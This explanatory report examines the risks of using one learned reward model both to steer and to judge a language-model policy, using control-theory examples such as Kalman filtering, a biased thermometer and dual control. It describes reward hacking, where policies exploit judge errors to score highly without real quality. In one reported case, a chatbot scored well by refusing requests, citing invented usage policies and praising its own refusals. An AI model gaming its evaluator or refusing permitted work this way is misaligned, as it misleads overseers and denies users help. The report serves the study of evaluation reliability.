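# Risks of using one learned model as both evaluator and controller of a policy

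## What it means for one model to steer and to judge

A reward model is a model trained to predict how good an AI system's output is, usually using examples of what people prefer. Developers use reward models to steer AI systems, for instance by training a chatbot to produce answers that score highly. They also use the scores to judge how good a system's answers are. When developers use the same reward model for both, its scores after steering may no longer be independent evidence of quality.

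Suppose a team trains a chatbot against a reward model, and the reward model's average score for answers to new prompts rises from 5 to 8. This doesn't prove that the chatbot has improved, because answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes would also raise the score. Testing on new prompts guards against memorisation, but not against errors in the reward model.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this situation in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They treated one large language model, gpt-oss-120b, as the source of truth, trained smaller models to imitate its scores from 0 to 9, and then used the smaller models' scores to train chatbots. Given enough training steps, most of the chatbots scored 9 on held-out prompts when graded by the judge that had trained them. When graded by gpt-oss-120b, the same chatbots ended with severe reward hacking,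 meaning that they earned high scores from their training judge without the quality those scores should track. A larger training judge delayed the problem but didn't prevent it. Even the largest judge, which had scored about 88 out of 100 for agreement with gpt-oss-120b before it was used for training, didn't prevent reward hacking.

Some published work is in the same position as the imaginary team. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) reports rising scores on held-out examples, but the scores come from the same judge that supplied the training reward. The paper doesn't check that judge against humans or other judges, and it doesn't treat the judge's reliability as settled.

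### Policies, reward models and probes

The policy is the system being steered, which in this report is usually a language model that answers a prompt. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, every layer of the network computes a vector of internal activations called the hidden state, and the last layer's hidden state determines the probability of each possible next token.

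A reward model usually starts out as a language model too. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard recipe. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers add a small linear layer that turns the model's final hidden state into a single number $r$, and training fits these numbers to the human choices through

$$P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \sigma(r_c - r_r), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

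The loss for each pair is $-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$, which shrinks as the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected answer's. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change it. Training therefore doesn't fix what a score of 8 means by itself. But if the team's rise from 5 to 8 holds for each prompt, the 3-point gap predicts that people would prefer the new answer to the old one about 95 times in 100, which could be checked by asking them.

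A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as factual accuracy, from a model's hidden states. It can have the same structure as the last layer of a reward model, but it takes its input from inside the policy, whereas a standard reward model runs the finished text through its own network. Steering the policy by changing its activations can therefore change the probe's output without first changing the text.

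### Ways of steering with a score

In the simplest method, the policy generates several answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the policy's weights.

A second option is to edit hidden states while the policy is writing. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing*, trained a small network called a value function. It predicts, from the hidden state partway through an answer, what score the reward model will give the finished text. At each token their method adds a vector $u$ to the hidden state $s$ and improves it by small steps along the value function's gradient:

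$$u \leftarrow u + \alpha \nabla_s V(s+u).$$

The step size $\alpha$ and the number of steps are small to keep the edited state close to the original. *Pref-CTRL* (2026) keeps this editing step but trains the value function with additional terms that use the hidden states of preferred and rejected answers.

Training on the score goes further because it changes the policy itself. The policy samples answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The cycle then repeats with the updated policy. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) points out that each update changes the material that later rounds learn from, so an error in the feedback can carry forward.

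### The chatbot as a control loop

Control theory, the branch of engineering that studies steering by feedback, has a vocabulary that keeps these jobs apart. Take a heated room. The state is what the engineer wants to influence, here the air temperature. A thermometer supplies a measurement, which may be noisy. An estimator turns measurements into a best guess of the state, and a controller uses that guess to set the heater. The same parts exist in a steered language model:

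| Part | Heated room | Picking answers | Editing hidden states | Training on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | Air temperature | The candidate answers, including their true quality | The hidden states, including the quality of the answer they lead to | The policy's weights, including the quality of the answers they produce |
| Measurement | Thermometer reading | Text of each candidate | Last layer's hidden state | Text of sampled answers |
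| Estimator | Filter that smooths the readings | Reward model | Value function | Reward model |
| Controller | Rule that sets the heater | Rule that returns the top score | Gradient step on the hidden state | Reinforcement learning algorithm |

*When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes training from human feedback in similar terms: the model is the system, human feedback is the signal and reinforcement learning is the controller. It leaves out the reward model, the estimator at issue here, even though human feedback mostly reaches the policy through that model's predictions. The paper also classes adding a steering vector to hidden states as state feedback. That description fits Kong and colleagues' method, where the vector depends on the current hidden state, better than it fits a fixed vector.

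The rules in the table's last row, such as "Return the top score", add almost nothing to the reward model's scores. Those scores in practice determine the result, so it makes sense to call the reward model the controller. If the team then reports the same model's scores, the model is also the evaluator. A model in both roles is called a shared model.

In control engineering, the separation principle gives exact conditions under which estimation and control can be designed separately. Control has a dual effect when it influences the estimator's future errors. These results assume a mathematical description of the system, which nobody has for a chatbot. Whether anything similar holds for reward models is a matter for argument and experiment. A reward model is also harder to check than a thermometer, which can be compared with a second one. No instrument measures the true quality of an answer,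 so experiments use human labels, answer keys or a stronger "gold" model instead.

### How the score loses value while the weights stay fixed

It may seem odd that a reward model could get worse when nobody has touched it. The notation of *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) helps. Write the error on an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

$$e(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - r^\star(x,y),$$

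the learned score minus the true one. With frozen weights, this error never changes for any given answer. But the team reports an average over the answers that the policy actually gives, and steering changes those answers. The average error can go from zero to large without any change in the function $e$.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several mechanisms by which optimising a measure makes it unreliable, three of which matter most here.

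Selection bias arises because steering favours both good answers and answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose the score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 3 points above average is then, on average, only 1.5 points better than average, even though the reward model is unbiased across all answers. The errors can also be systematic. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which measured this effect, gives the example of a reward model that uses length as a clue to quality because informative answers tend to be long. Selection then yields longer answers that are no more informative.

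Distribution shift occurs when steering moves the policy's answers away from the reward model's training data, to where the learned link between text and quality no longer holds. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the resulting "reward-model generalization gap" as the difference between how well the reward model predicts preferences on its training distribution and on the optimised policy's distribution. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to using a wind gauge in a stronger wind than it was designed for. Unlike selection bias, this error is present even in a single steered answer drawn at random.

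In metric manipulation, steering changes the score directly, without necessarily improving quality. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes the grades. Hidden-state editing comes closest to this because the value function takes as input the same vector that the edit changes. A small enough step along the gradient raises the value function's output by construction, whatever happens to the text, so the higher output is no evidence that the answer improved.

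These mechanisms call for different checks. A second judge with unrelated errors would expose selection bias. It may miss distribution shift if it was trained on similar data and fails on the same kinds of answers. The team would then need fresh human labels on steered answers. For metric manipulation, a sensible start is to run the finished text through an unedited network and score the result.

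A different model used as judge may not be independent, because its errors can correlate with those of the model that steered. Liu, Yu and colleagues also trained chatbots against judges that reason in writing before they score. Some of those chatbots also scored well under gpt-oss-120b, and one of these did so on a public benchmark with yet another model as judge. It scored well by refusing requests, citing invented usage policies and praising its own refusals.

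### What a judge has to get right

A judge can be accurate in some respects and not in others. Its average level is correct if the mean score over a set of answers matches their mean true quality. Its ranking is correct if better answers get higher scores. Its detection of rare bad outputs is correct if it gives low scores to the few answers that would do real harm. Picking the best of several answers to a prompt requires only a correct ranking. Claiming that a chatbot is right 80% of the time requires a correct average level, and deciding whether it is safe to release may depend on detection.

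Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, report results for a judge built by their own company that outputs the probability that an answer is correct. On hard mathematics problems, the judge ranked answers well, scoring a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one about 89% of the time. But its scores were much too high on average, with a mean of 0.28 when only 17% of the answers were correct. It is easy to build a judge with the opposite problem by giving every answer the overall success rate, which makes the average score exactly right but leaves the judge unable to rank answers.

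Agnihotri and Kapoor trace the judge's inflated scores to calibration data of mixed difficulty, a poor match for problems on which 83% of answers were wrong. Steering was not an obvious cause, since the share of wrong answers that passed as correct stayed at 9–10% throughout training. In their main run, on a broader set of problems, the judge's mean score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 training steps. So a model can steer a policy without its scores becoming inflated, at least over a short run with a small policy, a much larger judge and problems that have definite answers.

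Level and ranking are poor measures of how a judge handles rare failures. Suppose 10 of 10,000 answers are dangerous, and a judge orders the other 9,990 perfectly but puts the dangerous ones at the very top. It still gets about 99.8% of all pairs in the right order, and its mean score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is off by at most 0.001. Steering makes this worse, because a rule that returns the top-scoring answer will select exactly those dangerous answers. High scores therefore deserve particular suspicion. When Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge scored computer programs above 0.9, only about three quarters of them were right. The judge reads code without running it, so it can't see when an unusual input makes the program fail.

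### Why teams share a model anyway

Much of the reason for using one model in both roles is the compute that a second would need. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) covers a project in which generating the training data for a reward model took about 2,457 GPU-hours, some twenty times as long as training the model. Running a judge can also take a lot of compute. Liu, Yu and colleagues used four eight-GPU machines to train the policy and another four to host its reasoning judge. A second judge for evaluation would require more compute still, though it has fewer answers to score.

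Human labels are also scarce, so a team can put all its comparisons into one reward model or split them between two weaker ones. And sometimes one model is the most capable on the subject. An independent but less capable evaluator would share fewer errors with the controller but make more errors overall, and it isn't obvious in advance which evaluator would be worse. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, DeepSeek-V4 extends the sharing to the policy itself, which serves as its own reward model.

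Other teams use separate models for the training reward and the evaluation. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), the policy and its training judge are both Qwen models, so a Claude model does the main evaluation, and a DeepSeek model rescores a sample to check whether the training reward favoured a Qwen style. *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026) uses DeepSeek-V4-flash for the reward and a majority vote among three other models for the final evaluation, with human labels as the reference. One of the three voters is DeepSeek-V4-pro, and two models from the same developer may well make the same mistakes, but the majority rule prevents that one vote from deciding any item alone.

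## A linear system in which control leaves the estimator's accuracy unchanged

In the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem, which control theorists have fully worked out, the system is linear, the cost is quadratic and the noise is Gaussian (normally distributed). A single estimate is used both to control the system and to measure the result, and the control does not affect the estimate's accuracy. This is about the most favourable case for a shared model, but even here the shared estimate can be badly misleading.

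A well-insulated room makes the simplest example. Its temperature stays where it is unless something changes it. Let $x_t$ be the number of degrees above target at step $t$, $u_t$ the heating (or cooling, if negative) and $y_t$ the thermometer reading, also relative to the target. Then

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + w_t, \qquad y_t = x_t + v_t,$$

where $w_t$ is a random disturbance, such as a draught from an open door, and $v_t$ is the thermometer's noise. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and neither depends on the other, on its own past or on the heating.

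### Estimating and steering the temperature

The Kalman filter, the standard estimator for such systems, keeps a running estimate $\hat x_t$ of the state. At each step it predicts the next state from the old estimate and the known control, then moves the prediction part of the way towards the new reading:

$$\hat x^-_{t+1} = \hat x_t + u_t, \qquad \hat x_{t+1} = \hat x^-_{t+1} + L\,(y_{t+1} - \hat x^-_{t+1}).$$

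The gain $L$ depends on how uncertain the prediction is. If the estimate's error has variance $p$ after one reading, the next disturbance raises it to $p+1$. The gain that minimises the error is then $(p+1)/(p+2)$, and in this example the new error variance equals the same number. It stops changing when

$$p = \frac{p+1}{p+2}, \quad\text{so}\quad p^2+p-1=0 \quad\text{and}\quad p=\frac{\sqrt5-1}{2}\approx 0.618.$$

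A single reading has an error variance of 1, so the filter's use of earlier readings removes more than a third of it.

The controller multiplies the estimate by a number $K$, so $u_t = K\hat x_t$. If the goal is to minimize $x^2+u^2$ over the long run, the best $K$ is $-0.618$. As the penalty on heating shrinks to zero, the best $K$ approaches $-1$ and the controller cancels the whole estimated deviation. The rest of the example uses this simpler law, $u_t=-\hat x_t$.

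The same recipe covers any number of state variables. In the notation of Stanford's *Linear Quadratic Stochastic Control with Partial State Observation* (2009), a set of lecture notes, the system is $x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t$ with readings $y_t=Cx_t+v_t$. The cost adds up $x^\top Qx+u^\top Ru$ over time, and $W$ and $V$ are the covariances of the two noises. The gains are

$$L_t=\Sigma C^\top(C\Sigma C^\top+V)^{-1}, \qquad K_t=-(R+B^\top PB)^{-1}B^\top PA.$$

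Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the prediction error. The matrix $P$, which the designer computes backwards from the final step, measures the remaining cost. According to the notes, the filter's gain $L_t$ doesn't depend on $B$, $Q$ or $R$, and the controller's gain $K_t$ doesn't depend on $C$, $W$ or $V$. So one engineer can choose the filter's gain without knowing what the system is for, while another chooses the controller's gain without knowing how noisy the sensor is.

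### Why the control cancels

Write the estimate's error as $e_t=x_t-\hat x_t$. Subtracting the filter's equations from the room's gives

$$e_{t+1}=(1-L)(e_t+w_t)-L\,v_{t+1}.$$

The control has vanished. Heating raises the room's temperature and the filter's prediction by exactly the same amount, so the subtraction removes it. The error variance is the same even under a control law that ruins the room:

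| Control law | Variance of the room's temperature | Variance of the estimate's error |
|---|---|---|
| None, $u=0$ | Grows by 1 at each step | 0.618 |
| Cancel the estimate, $u=-\hat x$ | 1.618 | 0.618 |
| Double the estimate, $u=+\hat x$ | Roughly quadruples at each step | 0.618 |

The estimator's errors still make control less accurate. If the controller had access to the true temperature, it would leave only the latest disturbance, with variance 1. The other 0.618 in the middle row comes from the estimation error, and no control law can reduce it.

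The best possible estimate depends on the readings, and the readings depend on earlier control. The subtraction does not rule out a nonlinear control law that produces readings with more information about the noise. *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (Georgiou and Lindquist, 2011) says early work often missed this problem. Lecture notes from Polytechnique Montréal rule out the possibility by comparing two copies of the system with identical noise, one controlled and one left alone. Anyone who knows the past controls can subtract their effect from the controlled copy's readings and recover the other copy's readings, so the two records contain the same information. This works whenever time moves in steps, as it does for a language model that writes tokens or goes through training updates. In continuous time, Georgiou and Lindquist need extra restrictions on the control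 law.

Both arguments hold only if the filter has a record of the control. Baltieri and Buckley (2018), in *The modularity of action and perception revisited using control theory*, make this their main objection to applying the theory to brains, which may have no accurate copy of their own motor commands. In the room example, if the filter's prediction leaves out the heating while the controller applies $u=-\hat x$, the error variance rises from 0.618 to 0.864. With the heating off it stays at 0.618, so the estimator's accuracy depends on the control.

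### Separation and certainty equivalence

Under the separation principle, the best controller for a system with noisy readings combines the best estimator, designed without regard to the control task, with a control law that takes the estimate as its input. Under certainty equivalence, this control law is the one that would be best if the state were known exactly. The room's controller has both properties.

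Certainty equivalence came from economics, where Simon published it in 1956 for planning problems with a quadratic objective. Theil (1957), in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, gave conditions under which the best first action is the same as if every uncertain quantity equaled its mean. Wonham proved a separation theorem for continuous-time control in 1968. His proof allowed non-quadratic costs, but Georgiou and Lindquist note that it had restrictive technical assumptions, one of which requires as many sensor readings as state variables.

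The rule "replace everything uncertain by its mean" is ambiguous because the result depends on which variable describes the system. Suppose a quantity $a$ is 0 or 4 with equal probability, so its mean is 2. If we describe the same system using $b=\sqrt a$, which is 0 or 2, the mean of $b$ is 1, which gives $a=1$. In *The Certainty Equivalence Property in Stochastic Control Theory*, van de Water and Willems (1981) avoided this problem by finding the best action for each possible course of the noise, given what the controller has already done, and then averaging these actions over the courses consistent with the readings. They proved that the LQG problem has certainty equivalence in this sense.

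Baltieri and Buckley list the usual conditions for separation:

- The system and its sensors are linear.
- The noise is Gaussian.
- The designer knows the noise variances.
- The cost is quadratic.
- The estimator has access to all the inputs, including the control.

The list is a little too strict. The Polytechnique Montréal notes prove separation without Gaussian noise, as long as the noise has finite variance and is independent of the control. The Kalman filter may then not give the best estimate, and the designer has to compute it another way. A related condition is that control must not affect future uncertainty. Bar-Shalom and Tse linked this condition to certainty equivalence in a 1974 theorem, but *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited* (Derpich and Yüksel, 2022) gives a counterexample to it.

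### A thermometer that reads too high

Now suppose the thermometer reads $b$ degrees too high, so that $y_t=x_t+b+v_t$, and the filter's equations leave $b$ out. The error equation becomes

$$e_{t+1}=(1-L)(e_t+w_t)-L(v_{t+1}+b),$$

and the average error settles at $-b$. The estimate ends up $b$ degrees above the truth under every control law, with the same variance of 0.618 around that average. The control still has no effect on the estimator's accuracy.

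But the control has a large effect on the room, because it turns the estimate's error into an error in the actual temperature. The controller $u=-\hat x$ drives the estimate to an average of 0, and since the estimate is $b$ degrees too high, the true temperature settles at an average of $-b$. With $b=2$, the room averages 2 degrees below target while the estimate averages on target. Without the control, a room that happened to be on target would have had an estimate of $+2$.

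An engineer who used the same filter to evaluate the controller would see nothing wrong. The filter's figure for the average squared deviation from target is 1.618, the same as with a perfect thermometer. The true figure is $1.618+b^2$, or about 5.6 when $b=2$.

Collecting more data doesn't help either, because $x_t+b$ obeys the same equations that $x_t$ would if the thermometer were perfect. The gaps between readings and predictions, which engineers often check for signs of a faulty filter, still average 0 and have their usual variance. This depends on the perfect insulation. A real room loses more heat when it is warmer, so holding it at the wrong temperature takes an unexpected amount of heating. A filter that included $b$ as an unknown could use that difference to estimate $b$, but a steady draught could produce the same pattern.

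A second, accurate thermometer solves the problem. The difference between the two readings averages $b$ whatever the controller does. If the second thermometer has the same amount of noise, averaging 100 differences gives $b$ with a standard error of about 0.14 degrees. But if the second thermometer has the same factory fault as the first, their readings agree on average and the room stays cold.

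The analogy with reward models is closest when a team trains a policy to a fixed target, such as an average score of 8. If the reward model overrates every answer by 2 points, training stops at an average true quality of 6. Picking the highest-scoring answer depends only on the ranking, so the same error makes the reported score wrong but doesn't change which answer is picked. The choice can go wrong when the reward model overrates some answers more than others.

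### Optimal loops with no guaranteed margin

An offset leaves the room's control loop stable, but other modelling errors can make a loop unstable, so that small deviations grow without limit. Doyle (1978) showed in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* that LQG controllers have no guaranteed margin for such errors, so even a small one can make the loop unstable.

The comparison was with controllers that measure the whole state directly. These have a guaranteed gain margin of 6 decibels, which means that the strength of the control can be off by about a factor of two before the loop becomes unstable. Doyle built an example with two state variables and one sensor, in which the real control is $m$ times as strong as the filter's model assumes. The loop is unstable whenever

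$$m>1+\frac{1}{df}, \qquad d=2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}, \quad f=2+\sqrt{4+q}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the intensity of the disturbances and $q$ is the weight that the cost puts on deviations of the state. When both are 1, a control 6% stronger than expected is enough to make the loop unstable, and when both are 1,000, an excess of less than 0.1% is enough. In both cases, the filter and the control law are each optimal for the assumed system.

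When the real control differs from the modelled one, the control no longer cancels in the error equation, and a term proportional to $(m-1)u$ remains. The control then affects the estimator's error, which in turn affects the control.

Not every LQG loop is fragile. The insulated room stays stable until the heating is about 3.2 times as strong as modelled. Doyle concluded that optimality does not guarantee robustness, so designers have to test each system.

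He also suggested a remedy, designing the filter for more noise than the system really has. In *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, Hansen and Sargent reach a similar conclusion in economics, that a planner who worries that the model is wrong can keep the optimisation step as it is and change only the forecasts. With either remedy, an estimate adjusted to make the control safer is no longer the most accurate one under the model, so anyone who wanted an accurate report of the state would have reason to run a second estimator.

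### The case for sharing from reward prediction

Achille and Soatto (2017), in *A Separation Principle for Control in the Age of Deep Learning*, gave an argument that needs neither linearity nor Gaussian noise, and it is probably the best theoretical case for sharing. They consider a controller that has seen a history of measurements $y^t$ and has taken a history of actions $u^t$. A model compresses this history into a posterior $q_t$, a probability distribution over some internal variable given everything so far. The posterior is sufficient for reward if, for any future actions, it predicts the same distribution of rewards as the full history would:

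$$p(r_{t+k}\mid y^t,u^{t+k})=\int q(r_{t+k}\mid x_t,u_t^{t+k})\,q(x_t\mid y^t,u^t)\,dx_t.$$

Achille and Soatto conclude that some optimal policy then depends on the history only through $q_t$. The best action depends on the expected rewards of each alternative, which $q_t$ already determines. So a representation good enough to predict reward is also good enough for control, and a team that had such a model would gain nothing by training a separate one to choose actions.

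The theorem depends mostly on the assumption that $q_t$ predicts the right distribution of rewards for every possible action. If it does, its estimate of the policy's performance is also right, and a second evaluator would find no errors. Because the theorem assumes a correct evaluator, it can't be used to show that a learned reward model stays correct after steering. The assumption also covers actions that nobody has tried, which are the ones that strong steering tends to reach.

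A correct posterior is hard to achieve even without new kinds of answers. In the earlier example, an answer that scored 3 points above average was only 1.5 points better on average, so its score wasn't a correct posterior mean. The correct posterior mean would have been 1.5 points above average, and choosing the answer with the highest posterior mean would cause no overestimate.

Sufficiency is also about information, and a model can contain the right information but still produce a wrong score. The faulty thermometer's estimate contains everything an optimal controller needs, because subtracting $b$ corrects it completely. But someone has to know $b$, and in the insulated room they can only learn it from outside the loop.

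The posterior also has to account for past actions, as the Kalman filter does when it adds $u_t$ to its prediction. A standard reward model receives a prompt and an answer, but no record of how the policy came to produce that answer. The same text deserves more suspicion from a policy that has had thousands of updates against this reward model than from an unsteered policy, because the model is more likely to overrate the updated policy's answers.

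The proof also has a gap, because it compares fixed sequences of actions, whereas a good policy reacts to what it observes. Suppose you can take 70 cents now, or wait and call a coin toss for a dollar. On some days you see the coin before you call, and a notice each morning tells you whether you will. Any call fixed in advance wins half the time on either kind of day, so a summary of the history that omits the notice still predicts every reward correctly. But the best choice depends on the notice, because waiting is better only if you will see the coin. The gap closes if the summary must also predict later observations, as the Kalman filter's estimate and error variance do. The gap matters more for agents that act over many steps than for a chatbot that gives a single answer.

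Achille and Soatto caution that a sufficient representation is only as informative as the data it is built from, and they treat collecting better data as a separate problem.

### Which conditions a reward model meets

The comparison is most favourable for a reward model with frozen weights that reads finished answers:

| Condition | Frozen reward model |
|---|---|
| Control doesn't alter the sensor | Met. The same text gets the same score before and after steering. |
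| The estimator has a record of the control | Not met in normal use. Developers can log every step of the steering, but the reward model's input leaves it out. |
| The system and sensor are linear | Not met. Text and scores both come from neural networks. |
| The designer knows the error variance | Not met. Human labels can supply an estimate, but it may not hold for steered answers. |
| The cost is quadratic | Not met. Steering usually aims for the highest score it can get. |
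| The noise is independent of the control | Not met. The error depends on the answer, and steering changes the answer. |

Teams can break the one condition that is met, which is that control does not affect how observations arise. Editing hidden states that the scorer reads changes the input to the measurement, and retraining the reward model changes the sensor itself. *A Pontryagin Maximum Principle on the Belief Space for Continuous-Time Optimal Control* (2025) notes that separation fails when the control policy affects how observations arise. *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (2026) analyses systems that are linear except that the control changes the sensor's sensitivity, which makes the estimator's error depend on the control. The standard LQG law is still optimal in some of these systems, but in others it is a local maximum of the cost, so small changes to it would lower the cost.

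The separation theorem doesn't hold in general for nonlinear systems, though parts of it can. *Revisiting Certainty Equivalence* (2026) argues that estimation and control are inherently coupled in nonlinear systems, even without noise or modelling errors. In *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026), Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues proved a more limited result about stability and applied it to recurrent neural networks. In their setting, the estimator's error shrinks at a rate that doesn't depend on the controller, so using a neural network doesn't by itself rule out separation. But the proof requires the estimator to match the system's equations exactly, and nobody can write equations for what makes an answer good.

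The quadratic cost matters because it gives the controller a fixed target. Once the estimated temperature reaches that target, the room stops drifting, and the damage from a constant offset stays at $b^2$ however long the controller runs. A policy trained to raise its score has no such target. Developers often limit how far the policy moves by adding a penalty for distance from the original policy, but that penalty doesn't depend on whether the score is still accurate.

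Independent noise is probably the most important condition that a frozen reward model fails to meet. The thermometer's noise is fresh at every step, and no heating setting makes the next reading more likely to err in the favourable direction. A frozen reward model repeats its errors, so steering can move a policy towards behaviour that the model scores too highly, and the same model will make the same errors when it evaluates the result.

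## A system with unknown gain, where control decides what can be learned

In the insulated room, the filter could subtract the heating's effect because it was given the heater's exact strength. If that strength is unknown, the subtraction fails, and the choice of input affects how much the estimator can learn.

The Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum named this problem dual control in 1960. The controller has to bring the system to its target and also try inputs that reveal how the system responds. Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, equate it with what machine learning researchers now call Bayesian reinforcement learning. An ordinary adaptive controller uses only past observations, while a dual controller also considers what it is likely to learn from future ones.

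### What an input reveals

Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, use about the simplest system in which this happens:

$$y_t=\theta u_t+e_t.$$

Here $u_t$ is the input, $y_t$ is the measured response and $e_t$ is normally distributed noise with variance 1. The gain $\theta$ is a fixed but unknown number that sets how strongly the system responds to the input. When the input is zero, $y_t$ is only noise, so it contains no information about $\theta$.

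Suppose that, given the data so far, $\theta$ is normally distributed with mean $m$ and variance $P$. Dividing a reading by the input gives $y/u=\theta+e/u$, which is a direct measurement of $\theta$ with noise variance $1/u^2$. When independent, normally distributed pieces of evidence combine, the inverses of their variances add up. The new variance $P'$ therefore satisfies

$$\frac1{P'}=\frac1P+u^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P'=\frac{P}{1+Pu^2}.$$

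If $P=1$, an input of 0.1 reduces the variance to 0.990, an input of 1 reduces it to 0.5, and an input of 3 reduces it to 0.1. The variance formula doesn't contain the reading $y$, so a controller can calculate how much an input will reduce the variance before applying it. The reading affects only the new mean, $m'=m+P'u\,(y-um)$.

### The price of never experimenting

Let the cost of each step be $(u-\theta)^2$, so that the ideal input equals the gain. The controller observes $y$ but not the cost, since the cost of a single step at $u=0$ would be $\theta^2$ and would give away the size of $\theta$. Averaged over the possible values of $\theta$, the expected cost of a step is

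$$(u-m)^2+P.$$

With a prior mean of 0, a prior variance of 1 and ten steps, a controller that follows certainty equivalence treats its best guess as the truth and sets $u=0$. The reading is then pure noise, so the controller learns nothing and its best guess stays at 0 at every step. Its expected cost is 1 per step, or 10 in total.

A controller that starts with a trial input of 1 incurs a loss of 2 on the first step and halves the variance. If it then sets the input to its latest estimate at each of the other nine steps, it incurs a loss of at most 0.5 per step, so its total loss is at most 6.5. The total will usually be lower, because the later inputs are rarely exactly zero, and any nonzero input reduces the variance further.

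Trials can also be too large. A trial input of $u$ adds $1+u^2$ to the total cost and leaves a variance of $1/(1+u^2)$ for the nine steps that follow. By this calculation, the best size is about 1.41, which gives a total of at most 6. A trial input of 3 would add 10, as much as the total without any experimenting. Whether a trial helps also depends on the number of steps. With only two steps, no trial lowers the total, but with three, a trial input of about 0.64 lowers it from 3 to 2.83 or less.

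Certainty equivalence does so badly here because the prior mean is exactly zero. With a prior mean of 0.5, the same rule would apply an input of 0.5 and reduce the variance to 0.8 as a side effect. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, call this accidental learning. They compared several control rules, with 10,000 simulated runs each, on a two-step problem with an unknown gain and a constant push away from the target.

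When the prior mean of the gain was 0, certainty equivalence and three other rules, including one that allows for uncertainty about the gain, gave a first input of 0 and an average cost of 24.10. The best first input was 1.67, with a cost of 17.60. Bar-Shalom and Tse's approximate dual controller gave a first input of 2.40, with a cost of 18.70.

The other cases show that dual control does not always call for larger inputs. In five of the seven cases, the best first input was smaller than the certainty-equivalent one. In one of these, certainty equivalence applied an input of 5.30 when 2.46 would have been best, which raised the cost from 12.50 to 17.18. Caution can be better because a large input through a poorly known gain has a large and unpredictable effect.

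### How caution can stop the learning

Caution can go too far, as Klenske and Hennig show with a system whose state $x$ the controller observes exactly. In a simplified version, the state changes by $x_{k+1}=x_k+bu_k+\xi_k$, where $\xi_k$ is noise with variance 1 and the gain $b$ has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. If the target is 0 and inputs are free, certainty equivalence and the rule that minimises the expected squared deviation at the next step are

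$$u_{\text{CE}}=-\frac{x}{\mu}, \qquad u_{\text{cautious}}=-\frac{\mu x}{\mu^2+\sigma^2}.$$

Suppose the state is 1 unit from its target, with $\mu=1$ and $\sigma^2=99$:

| Rule | Input | Expected squared deviation at the next step | Variance of the gain afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 2 | 99 |
| Cautious | −0.01 | 1.99 | About 98 |
| Certainty equivalence | −1 | 100 | 0.99 |

The cautious controller barely acts because it is uncertain about the gain, so it learns too little to reduce that uncertainty. Control theorists call this the turn-off phenomenon, a name that appears in the title of Wittenmark's *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control* (1971). The certainty-equivalence controller learns almost everything about the gain in one step, but it controls the system very badly in doing so.

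The lecture slides in DTU Compute's *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (2024) recommend cautious control only for systems whose parameters are constant or nearly constant. If the gain drifts, uncertainty about it grows while the controller is idle, which makes the controller even more cautious.

The controller in the ten-step example was idle for a different reason. It ignored its uncertainty entirely, and its best guess happened to call for no input. *A continuous time formulation of stochastic dual control* (2020) has a similar case where two hypotheses about the system are equally likely and the expected effect of any input is zero. In that case, a controller that doesn't plan to learn would neither act nor learn for the whole run.

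The general remedy is to include the value of learning when choosing an input, but the calculation is rarely feasible. Even for two steps of Klenske and Hennig's system, the expected cost has no closed form. They estimated it by sampling and found that the best first inputs lay on either side of zero. Exact solutions exist for some special cases. Rantzer (2026), in *Minimax optimal dual control*, derived one for linear systems with a single input, where the aim is to perform well under the worst disturbances and parameters. The resulting controller experiments when worthwhile and uses certainty equivalence once it has enough data.

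### The dual effect defined

Let $I_k$ be the record of all readings up to step $k$ and all the controls before it. The best estimate of the state $x_k$ is its mean given that record, and the error is

$$\tilde x_k=x_k-\mathbb E[x_k\mid I_k].$$

In the definition that Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, takes from Bar-Shalom and Tse's work of 1974, the control has no dual effect of order $r$ if the $r$-th central moment of this error, given the record, doesn't depend on past controls. The case that matters most is $r=2$, where the moment is the error covariance

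$$\Sigma_k=\mathbb E[\tilde x_k\tilde x_k^\top\mid I_k].$$

In the insulated room, $\Sigma$ settled at 0.618 under every control law, so the control had no second-order dual effect. When the gain $\theta$ is unknown, the error variance of its estimate after one step is $P/(1+Pu^2)$. This variance depends on the control $u$, so the control has a dual effect.

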